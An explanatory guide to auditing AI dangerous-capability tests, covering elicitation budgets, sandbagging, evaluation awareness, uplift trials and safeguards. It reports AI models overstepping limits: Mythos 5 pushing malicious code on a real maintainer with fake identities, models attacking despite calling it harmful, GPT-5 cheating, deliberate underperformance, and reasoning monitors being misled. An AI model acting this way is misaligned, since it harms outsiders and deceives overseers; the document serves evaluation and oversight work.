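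Evaluators can have legitimate reasons to use a small budget anyway. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens, and deliberately simple agent software, so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI states that this approach understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks with the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt without it. Results from a small budget are useful for tracking progress, but a developer should not use them to rule out a capability.

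### Judging whether the effort was enough

No outsider can prove that testers got the most out of a model, but several checks will catch a weak effort.

An auditor can check whether the testers had at least the resources of the actor in the threat model. Criminals who want to disable a hospital's records might spend $10,000 on the attack. At $10 a run, that buys 1,000 attempts, so testers who make one attempt per task are trying much less hard than the criminals could. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this approach as replacing the people a developer worries about with testers who are at least as dangerous. This is difficult when elicitation methods keep improving after the release. For a model with public weights, the testers would have to stand in for the entire machine learning research community, which a developer probably cannot arrange.

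Another sign of weak effort is a score that is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

> growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in token budget, and anything under 1 point counts as weak. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, its growth is about 10 points. At that pace it would reach 53% with 100 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million could not rule out a dangerous level of 50%. All ten models that AISI tested on its capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even AISI's scores for them are lower bounds.

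A flat curve is better evidence, but a time limit or software that loses track of long tasks can also flatten a curve. It used to be safer to assume that a model had a natural ceiling. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that early reasoning models stopped benefiting from extra computing power at about the largest amount they had used on a task in training. Some models now keep improving far beyond that amount, in at least some domains, so testers can no longer assume that it is sensible to stop at the training maximum.

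The most informative check is to read the transcripts of failed runs. Suppose a model passes 10 of 40 tasks (25%). The testers read the 30 failures and find that the model ran out of tokens in 6, used the wrong format in 5, refused in 3, and was truly stuck in 16. If it had passed the 14 tasks where it wasn't stuck, it would have scored 60%. The testers should then report a range from 25% to 60%, fix what they can, and run those tasks again. Outsiders seldom get the transcripts, but a developer can easily publish a count like this. Such problems can affect many runs. On TerminalBench, when models got no feedback, about a third of McFadyen and colleagues' runs ended because the budget was exhausted.

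When testers keep adjusting prompts until a model passes particular tasks, the score may reflect those adjustments more than the model's ability. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines suggest refining methods on one set of tasks and taking the final score from another. An auditor should check for that separation, particularly when a developer reports a big gain from a custom prompt.

Comparing the developer's score with outside results on the same model also helps. If someone else scored higher on the same tasks under the same rules, the developer's score cannot be the model's limit, and the developer should explain the difference. The comparison is weaker if the outsiders relied on the developer for information. For example, METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on its own tests and partly on what OpenAI told it about several matters, including elicitation, so the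 assessment is not fully independent confirmation that the elicitation was good.

The margin below a threshold has to allow for better elicitation by outsiders as well as by the developer. A developer can retest its own model when better software appears, but it cannot recall stolen weights. METR (2024) recommended a safety margin for this reason and tried to estimate it by measuring how much modest extra work on elicitation raised the scores of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Developers could do the same. If the last two weeks of work raised a score from 20% to 32%, the testers had probably not finished and the margin should be wide, but a narrower one might be enough if the score rose only from 31% to 32%. A margin measured on an old model may be too small for a new one, because newer models gain more from larger budgets.

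### Whether full effort overstates the danger

The obvious objection is that most people will never use a model this way. They don't have a helpful-only version, they don't fine-tune the model, and nobody tells them which of ten answers is correct. A score that depends on these advantages is weak evidence of what an ordinary user will achieve, and a developer that acts on it may restrict a useful model unnecessarily.

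The objection is correct about predictions. To estimate how much harm a model will cause, a developer needs to know what typical attackers can do, and McFadyen and colleagues note that low-budget results are informative about people with few resources.

It is much weaker as a defense of a claim that a model cannot do something. Such a claim is about the limit of what the model can do, and for many threats it has to hold for the most capable attacker in the threat model, not the average one. Some of the advantages are also easier to get than they seem. In AISI's simulated attacks on company and industrial networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI found that this required no particular technical skill from the operator. Agent software also spreads quickly, because one skilled person can write it and thousands of unskilled people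 can download it.

Measuring the cost per success, as the security lab Irregular proposes, could settle some of these disputes. This is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run and a 5% success rate, each success costs $200, which almost any criminal could afford. If a run costs $100 and one in 10,000 succeeds, each success costs $1 million, and the objection is strong for every attacker except governments and the richest criminal groups.

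Developers can avoid much of the argument by reporting scores for several levels of effort, from the public product with an ordinary budget to a fine-tuned model with a very large budget. The relevant score depends on how the claim is worded. "Novices cannot do this with our app" requires a good test with realistic users, while "the model cannot do this" requires the highest score anyone has achieved.

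## Checking whether the model was performing for the test

Even thorough testing can give a misleading result if the model changes its behavior because of the test. A model may deliberately perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. It may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Sandbagging undermines claims about what a model can do, because a model that hides an ability fails a test just as a model without it would. Evaluation awareness mainly undermines claims about what a model is inclined to do. If a model avoids tampering with other people's computers only when it suspects a test, a perfect score doesn't show how it will behave with customers. The two problems are connected because a model usually has to recognize a test to fail it strategically.

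Better prompts solve neither problem. They help a model that is trying to succeed and lacks instructions, tools or time, but a model can still fail deliberately with a better prompt. Telling a model "this is not a test" doesn't help much either, because a tester could write that too.

### Looking for hidden abilities

Researchers mostly study sandbagging in models they have made to sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team built models that underperform under certain conditions, and a blue team had to tell them apart from benign ones.

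The red team had to prove that each sandbagging model was hiding an ability and had not lost it in training. Each model therefore had a password that had to raise its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. The gain also had to be replicable and statistically significant on 100 samples. Suppose the password fixes 15 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones. The gain is 10 points, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time, so the model qualifies. If the password fixes 20 and spoils 10, the gain is the same, but chance would produce a split that uneven about 10% of the time, so the model does not qualify.

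The password also shows why prompting is a weak check. A tester who doesn't know it could try a thousand other prompts and get the same low score each time.

The red team could also build benign models that looked suspicious, which penalized the blue team for raising false alarms. False alarms matter a lot when sandbagging is rare. If 5% of models sandbag, and a check catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the rest, only about 30% of the flagged models are sandbagging.

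These models are an imperfect stand-in for a model that works out that failing would serve its own goals, because they underperform only as the red team trained them to. The researchers allowed this training because future models may not need to write out their reasoning to decide when to sandbag, though the researchers thought this assumption was probably too cautious for models at the time.

Fine-tuning is a more promising remedy than prompting because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But a jump in the score can mean either that the model was hiding the ability or that it has just learned it. If a model goes from 20% to 70% after training on 50 examples, the testers should give the same training to a comparable model they have no reason to suspect. If that model reaches only 25%, the first one was probably hiding the ability.

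The explanation makes no difference if the model's weights are public, since users can do the same training. Fine-tuning also requires correct answers to train on, which testers may lack for problems too hard for their own experts.

### What evaluators accept as reassurance

When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself while it works. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. It also found many cases of GPT-5 cheating on tasks. Finding them this way is reassuring in one respect, because it shows that GPT-5 did not keep all of its misconduct out of its reasoning.

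METR also has evidence that such reviews work better for complicated behavior. It gave models clues to tasks that were otherwise infeasible and checked whether an automated monitor could tell when a model had used one. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the monitor could almost always tell from that reasoning. A model would probably also need written reasoning to fail 30 long tasks convincingly, but probably not to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning is therefore less reassuring for multiple-choice tests.

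Evaluators can also look for unexplained dips in performance, such as a model failing easy problems while solving hard ones of the same kind, or scoring below its weaker predecessor. Many dips have causes other than sandbagging. For example, the leaked clue about the number of correct answers could explain Astra's 0% on the protein test. A model that sandbags carefully might also leave no dip. If earlier models scored 40%, 50% and 60%, a new model that could score 85% but deliberately scores 65% will fit the trend.

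The third kind of reassurance comes from the developer. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. Outsiders can't see how a company trained its model, so METR had little choice but to ask. An auditor would want to know, for instance, whether training ever penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since that could teach it to leave incriminating thoughts out. But these answers are the developer's own claims, so an auditor should note which of the evaluator's conclusions would fail if an answer were wrong. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

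### How often models recognize a test

Evaluators measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by looking for signs of it in what the model writes or by using interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity. These tools can detect awareness that the model never mentions.

Models often recognize when they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and about working with a lot of autonomy, which are among those where an honest result matters most.

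For later models, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognizing a test changed Mythos 5.2's behavior.

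The objection is a good one, because recognition does no harm to a test if the model behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic's instructions to Claude allow it to point out a suspected test but ask it to act as if the consequences may be real. To see how much the effect can matter, suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of test runs, recognizes the test in a share *w*, and never misbehaves when it does. Its rate of misbehavior in the remaining runs is then

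> m / (1 − w)

If *m* is 1% and *w* is 43%, the rate is about 1.8%, so the test result was not far off. If *w* is 90%, the rate is 10%. If *w* is 99%, the model misbehaves every time it fails to recognize a test. The formula assumes that the model is no more likely to recognize a test in the runs where it would be most tempted to misbehave. If it is more likely to recognize a test in those runs, as the pattern for Mythos Preview suggests, the true rate could be higher.

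Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure the effect more directly by weakening the internal activity that represents "this is a test" and running the same scenarios again. If misbehavior rises from 1% to 6%, recognizing the test probably explains much of the original low rate. They also need to test an unrelated change of the same size as a control, because tampering with a model can degrade its behavior in general. Outsiders usually can't run this experiment, so an auditor should look for it in the developer's report and note if it is missing. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

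### The Mythos 5 test

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in the nine runs out of 43 mentioned earlier. In the worst run, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

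Some of the instructions were faulty because they barred the model from the network it needed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the misconduct, since UK AISI also saw it in runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

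Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may behave worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt, so a test may overstate how badly it would behave in real use. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the reverse, that a model may behave better when it suspects its conduct is being tested, and the test will then understate the danger.

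In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation at AISI to find out how much the belief mattered. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, including one that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope.

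After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Of the six other models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

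Asking a model what it would do is weak evidence for a safety claim, because the model can give the right answer in an interview and act differently during a long task.

The replays also show how reading a model's reasoning can fail. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid justifications that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. The invalid justifications always favored the conclusion that let the model continue. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, similar reasoning would probably have kept the company's monitor from flagging the attack.

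Summaries of the reasoning are even worse evidence. Depending on the model, 15% to 45% of the transcripts with summarized reasoning contained refusals to continue the task, and the researchers think the refusals came from the model that wrote the summaries. A reviewer without the full reasoning might have concluded that the attacker had refused.

The researchers advise developers not to discount misconduct when the model said it was in a simulation. The incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while attacking a real person. OpenAI has also reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work is real.

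### Better training or better recognition

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, ran eight models on them several times each, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
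| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column affects how to interpret some of the scores. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected or met practical obstacles, so its 0% is poor evidence of good intentions. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, and its rate might have been higher in longer runs. Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated.

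Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic and AISI explain this differently. They investigated together but published separate analyses on October 23. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic suggests improved alignment training may have contributed. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit better alignment, because the newer models also recognized the test much more often. In the replays of the incident, models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterward.

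These positions are closer than they sound, since training "may have contributed" even if recognition did too. Recognition is unlikely to explain everything, at least in its simplest form. Suppose Mythos 5.1 is exactly as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 and holds back only when it recognizes a test. If it had recognized 90% of the runs, it would have attacked in about 6%, or 18 of 300, but it attacked in only one. It would have had to recognize more than 99% of the runs for recognition alone to produce a rate that low.

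That condition is demanding but could be met. The opportunity to attack an outsider may itself make a model suspicious, so that it recognizes the test just when it could attack. Recognition could also explain part of the drop. If Mythos 5.1 recognized 90% of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of them, its rate in the rest would be about 3%, which is far below 60% but ten times the measured rate.

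Another test found far more misconduct by the same model. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behavior. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable. An auditor should accept that Mythos 5.1 did better on both tests but reject any claim that 0.3% is its rate of such attacks in use.

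Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 makes no such claim in its summary, and it keeps the August risk report's "low" rating for misalignment.

More evidence could narrow the disagreement. AISI could publish separate attack rates for runs with and without signs that the model recognized the test, though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic could suppress this recognition in Mythos 5.1 and rerun AISI's scenarios. It also has details of the newer models' training that AISI's researchers say they lack. The researchers used Opus 5, one of the eight models under test, to simulate the environments and classify the results, so repeating the tests with a different judge would also help. METR is due to review the incident independently.

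More realistic tests would help most but are the most dangerous. AISI's challenge in July was realistic partly because it gave the models access to the real internet, which is how Mythos 5 reached a real maintainer. Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. This change protects outsiders, but a restricted network may make the test easier for the next model to detect.

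## Checking what the result is compared with

The same score can look alarming or harmless, depending on the comparison. In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, a model that anyone can download. Beam scored 52% on a test of practical virology, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That looks dangerous compared with human experts, who scored 21.1%, but ordinary compared with the best of 12 other downloadable models, which scored 56.4%.

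Both baselines are legitimate, but they answer different questions.

| Baseline | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | Is the model as able as a specialist? | Whether a novice could make use of that ability |
| Novices with ordinary tools, such as web search | Does the model add to what people can already do? | What more skilled people could do with it |
| The developer's previous model | Has the ability changed? | Whether the previous model was safe |
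| Rival models | Does this release add to the risk? | Whether the rivals are already dangerous |

An auditor should check that the baseline fits the claim. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. This comparison shows that the ability has not declined, but it does not measure how much either model would help an attacker.

A developer can also change baselines as its models improve. While a model scores below experts, the expert baseline supports a claim of safety. Once a later model outscores them, the developer can argue that written tests don't measure laboratory skill, or that rival models score just as high. Either argument may be correct, but if the developer previously relied on the expert baseline, it should explain why it no longer does.

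### What is behind a human score

A human baseline such as "experts scored 21.1%" depends on who took the test and under what conditions. Under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, developers should describe the people tested, how they were recruited, what they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and how the researchers got them to perform well. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be feasible or appropriate and offer another comparison.

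Reports often leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. These benchmarks are not safety tests, but McCaslin and colleagues describe similar problems in developers' reports, such as claims that a model is "above human average" without a clear account of how expert the humans were. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives 10 points for stating human performance and 15 for also explaining how the researchers measured it.

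Expert baselines can represent different levels of expert performance. Reflection AI took several of its expert baselines from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and on two of the tests the baseline is slightly above the median expert's score. OpenAI's threshold on TroubleshootingBench was the 80th percentile of its experts' scores. A model could easily be "above expert level" by the first standard but below it by the second.

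The participants' time and motivation also affect the comparison. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert baselines. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues. At work, a specialist can spend a week on a problem and ask colleagues for help, so the experts' scores are probably lower than they would be under normal working conditions. Most of the novices who did the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, but also less reason to try hard than a committed attacker would have.

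The humans and the model may also be given different tasks. On two of SecureBio's tests, experts answered only questions matched to their specialties, while the models answered every question. This favors the experts, which makes the models' lead more impressive.

The scoring method can exaggerate Beam's lead over the experts. Each question on the virology test lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If each question had six statements and the judgments were independent, someone who judged 77% of statements correctly would get about 21% of the questions right, and someone who judged 90% correctly would get about 53%. Beam's score is about two and a half times the experts' score, but the difference in knowledge could be much smaller.

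### How an uplift trial works

An expert baseline can't show whether a model helps anyone do something harmful. Researchers measure that with an uplift trial, which compares people who have the AI with people who don't:

1. The researchers decide which kind of attacker they are worried about and recruit people with similar skills.
2. They write down the main outcome, how they will analyze it, and how large a gain would matter.
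3. They assign people at random to work with the AI or with ordinary tools only, so that the groups differ only by chance.
4. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and the researchers keep the second group, the control group, away from AI.
5. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it.
6. The researchers calculate the difference between the groups and the uncertainty around it.

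Suppose 15 of 50 people succeed with AI and 10 of 50 succeed without it. The gain is 10 percentage points. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates and *n₁* and *n₂* the sizes of the groups, the 95% interval is roughly

> (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The interval runs from about −7 to +27 points and includes zero, so the developer can accurately report "no significant uplift". But the same data are compatible with a gain of 27 points, which would more than double the success rate.

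The trial was too small to settle the question. If the AI really raised success from 20% to 30%, a trial with 50 people per group would find a significant difference only about one time in five. Finding it four times in five would take about 290 people per group. An auditor should therefore ask whether a gain as large as the upper end of the confidence interval would be acceptable.

Rare successes are even harder to study. If a model raised a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 0.1% to 0.5%, the risk would be five times as high, but a trial would need roughly 3,000 people per group to detect the change reliably. So researchers often measure partial progress or grade written plans instead, and then have to argue that these outcomes predict success at the real task.

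### What the biological trials found

Five biological trials from 2025 and 2026 reached very different results, largely because they measured different things. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions and computer-based tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly by Amazon researchers, had people plan attacks. Anthropic and Reflection AI also asked for written plans.

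| Trial | Participants | Model | Baseline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly from mid-2025 | Internet without AI | 5.2% completed the laboratory work with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4 | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic | Not given with the result | Claude Opus 4 | Internet without Claude | Plans scored 63% with AI, 25% without |
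| Gupta and colleagues | 527, about a quarter of them in biology | An unnamed pre-release model | Web search | No "material uplift" in biology |
| Reflection AI | 20 | Beam | Kimi K3, a rival model | Plans scored 0.4 on average with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues had participants grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together model the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got no instructions and had to choose their own materials. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know who had used AI. The researchers relaxed the criterion for producing the virus after the study, but before they knew which group each participant was in.

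Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three steps. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group to succeed. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. More people in the AI group than in the control group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These models probably helped novices somewhat but did not make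 most of them competent. The researchers caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

Zhang and colleagues found much greater uplift in their computer-based trial, probably because participants had to produce answers rather than living cells. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. The 4.16 figure depends heavily on ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, who did all the written tasks. They alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability can't easily explain the gain, but ten people are a small sample of possible attackers.

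Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outperformed novices who used them. An uplift trial therefore measures how well people use AI as well as what the AI can do. The uplift from the same model could rise as people get better at using it.

For the planning trials, Gupta and colleagues set their criteria before collecting data, which few earlier studies had done. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and cover at least 10% of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. A model that greatly helped with new plans but not with revisions would not meet the criteria, so "no material uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift".

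The test of revisions also lacked a proper control group. Participants wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second, but the people who never got AI did not return for a second day. Any improvement could have come partly from the extra day. Radiological weapons was the only area that met the criteria. Amazon then trained the model further and changed its content filters, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when tested again.

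In Anthropic's trial, Opus 4 users scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below the company's threshold of 2.8. The threshold corresponds to a score of 70%, which is within the reported range of 63% ± 13 points, so the trial did not clearly rule out an uplift that high. The ratio also depends on how well the control group does. If that group had scored 40% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 1.6. Control groups may now score higher because ordinary search engines include AI summaries, which would lower the ratio even if the model were just as dangerous. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both withheld those summaries from their control groups, and an auditor should check whether other trials did the same.

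Reflection AI compared ten novices using Beam with ten using Kimi K3. Participants spent five hours planning how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small but concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial could not show this because it had no group working without AI. Ten people per group are also too few to rule out uncommon successes. Even if all ten Beam users had scored zero, the true share of such people who could score above zero might be as high as 26%.

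Reflection AI treated the score of 56 as an outlier that made the averages unreliable. That is statistically correct, but a biosecurity expert might care most about the participant who got that score, because an attack needs only one capable novice. A developer should therefore find out whether the participant already knew some biology, got lucky, or used the model especially well.

### How long the results stay useful

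Most of these trials tested models that are now several generations old. When Anthropic reported on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it listed the trial result for Opus 4, released nine months earlier, because it had not repeated the trial. Anthropic explained that it uses these expensive trials to decide whether weaker models need its stronger safeguards, which its strongest models get anyway. This is a sensible way to make that decision, but it means Anthropic did not measure uplift for the model that could offer the most.

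Scores on written tests suggest that trial results can go out of date quickly. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a version of the virology test that included images. By November, several models that anyone can download scored above 50% on the text-only version. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a 2025 trial shows what a novice could do with a current model.

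Laboratory skill may also become less of an obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. The result concerns one step in a well-equipped laboratory, but someone with access to such a robot would need less manual skill for that step.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that developers rely too much on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, as a barrier to misuse. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One case cannot show how often untrained people succeed, and success with explosives may not carry over to viruses. Hong and colleagues' trial gives Brent and McKelvey's argument some support, since more than half of the control group learned to grow cells,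 a task that experts had expected to depend on tacit knowledge. But so few people completed the whole sequence that practical difficulty still seems to matter a great deal.

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial that recruits only novices could therefore find little uplift and miss a larger effect on a more dangerous group.

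### The dispute over marginal risk

Reflection AI's rating of Beam depends mainly on comparing it with rival models. Beam beat the expert figure on all four of its biological knowledge tests and came first among 13 models on one about human pathogens. Reflection AI still rated its biological risk "Limited", which means that Beam does not materially add to the threat from comparable downloadable models.

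There is good reason to consider marginal risk, because an assessment that ignored existing models would overestimate how much harm the developer could prevent. If an attacker can already download Kimi K3, withholding Beam would do little to stop the attack and would deprive legitimate users of a useful model. A new model might also refuse more dangerous requests than its rivals. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while ten of the 12 other models refused 35.9% or fewer.

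But every developer can truthfully make this argument at once, as in the earlier example of ten equally capable models. The total risk can also rise, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If one company releases a dangerous downloadable model by mistake, later developers can cite it to justify their own releases, and nobody can recall the copies people already have.

A new model can also give an attacker more help even if its average score only matches those of existing models, because it may succeed on steps where they fail. Suppose three models each give correct help with half of the difficult steps in an attack, and their successes are independent. If the attacker can tell which answers are right, one model helps with 50% of the steps, two with 75%, and three with 87.5%. The third model adds 12.5 percentage points even though it is no better than the first. In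 practice, models probably fail on many of the same steps, so the gain would be smaller.

Even the ranking can depend on the scoring method, so a developer could choose whichever ranking suits its argument. On a test of evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, Beam ranked eleventh of 13 by average score but fifth by its best of three attempts.

Anthropic has changed its position on marginal risk. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It moved away from that approach in February 2026, citing a "collective action problem" in which the total risk depends on several developers, so one company cannot keep it low alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did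 not adopt similar ones. The old promise was therefore less firm than many readers believed, but it gave them an absolute standard to hold the company to.

One answer to the dispute is to report both marginal and industry-wide risk. For each threat in its February report, Anthropic assessed the marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and also the risk across the industry. GovAI sees this as a way for the company to signal that industry-wide risk has become unacceptable. Mowshowitz welcomed the same practice in the August report. Reporting both seems clearly better than reporting marginal risk alone, because readers can then see how much danger the developer considers normal.

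In February, Anthropic defined industry-wide risk as the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. By that definition, it judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible". But several companies release models that anyone can download and run without filters like Anthropic's. An auditor should therefore not quote Anthropic's rating as an estimate of the total risk from today's AI industry, which could be considerably higher.

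## Checking which safeguards were in place

According to ai.rud.is, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic put Fable 5 behind a wider set of filters for general release and offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Because of the extra filters, an attacker may be unable to get from Fable 5 what testers got from Mythos 5, and a harmless result from Fable 5 is no evidence that Mythos 5 is harmless.

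Every published result should specify which safeguards were active during the test. "With safeguards" is too vague. Refusal training is part of the model, but filters, monitoring and access limits are separate, and testers can switch some of them off and leave others on. For instance, Mythos 5 was running without its cybersecurity filters when it attacked outsiders during UK AISI's test. The test is good evidence of how the model behaves, but Fable 5's filters might have blocked the same attack.

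### What each kind of result supports

| | Dangerous result | No dangerous result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards off | The model has the ability, but users may not be able to reach it | The model probably lacks the ability, if the testers tried hard enough |
| Safeguards on | Users can reach the ability, at least with as much effort as the testers made | The safeguards worked, the model lacks the ability, or the testers were weak attackers |

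Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons. This finding gives Anthropic a reason to build safeguards, but it doesn't show what a Fable 5 user can extract.

A developer that claims a model can't do something needs to show that the model fails at it with safeguards off. Failure with safeguards on is easy to mistake for this evidence. A model that refuses to troubleshoot a virology experiment may still be able to identify what went wrong, so a refusal during a capability test is missing data. OpenAI addressed this by reporting Astra's biology scores with refusals counted both ways.

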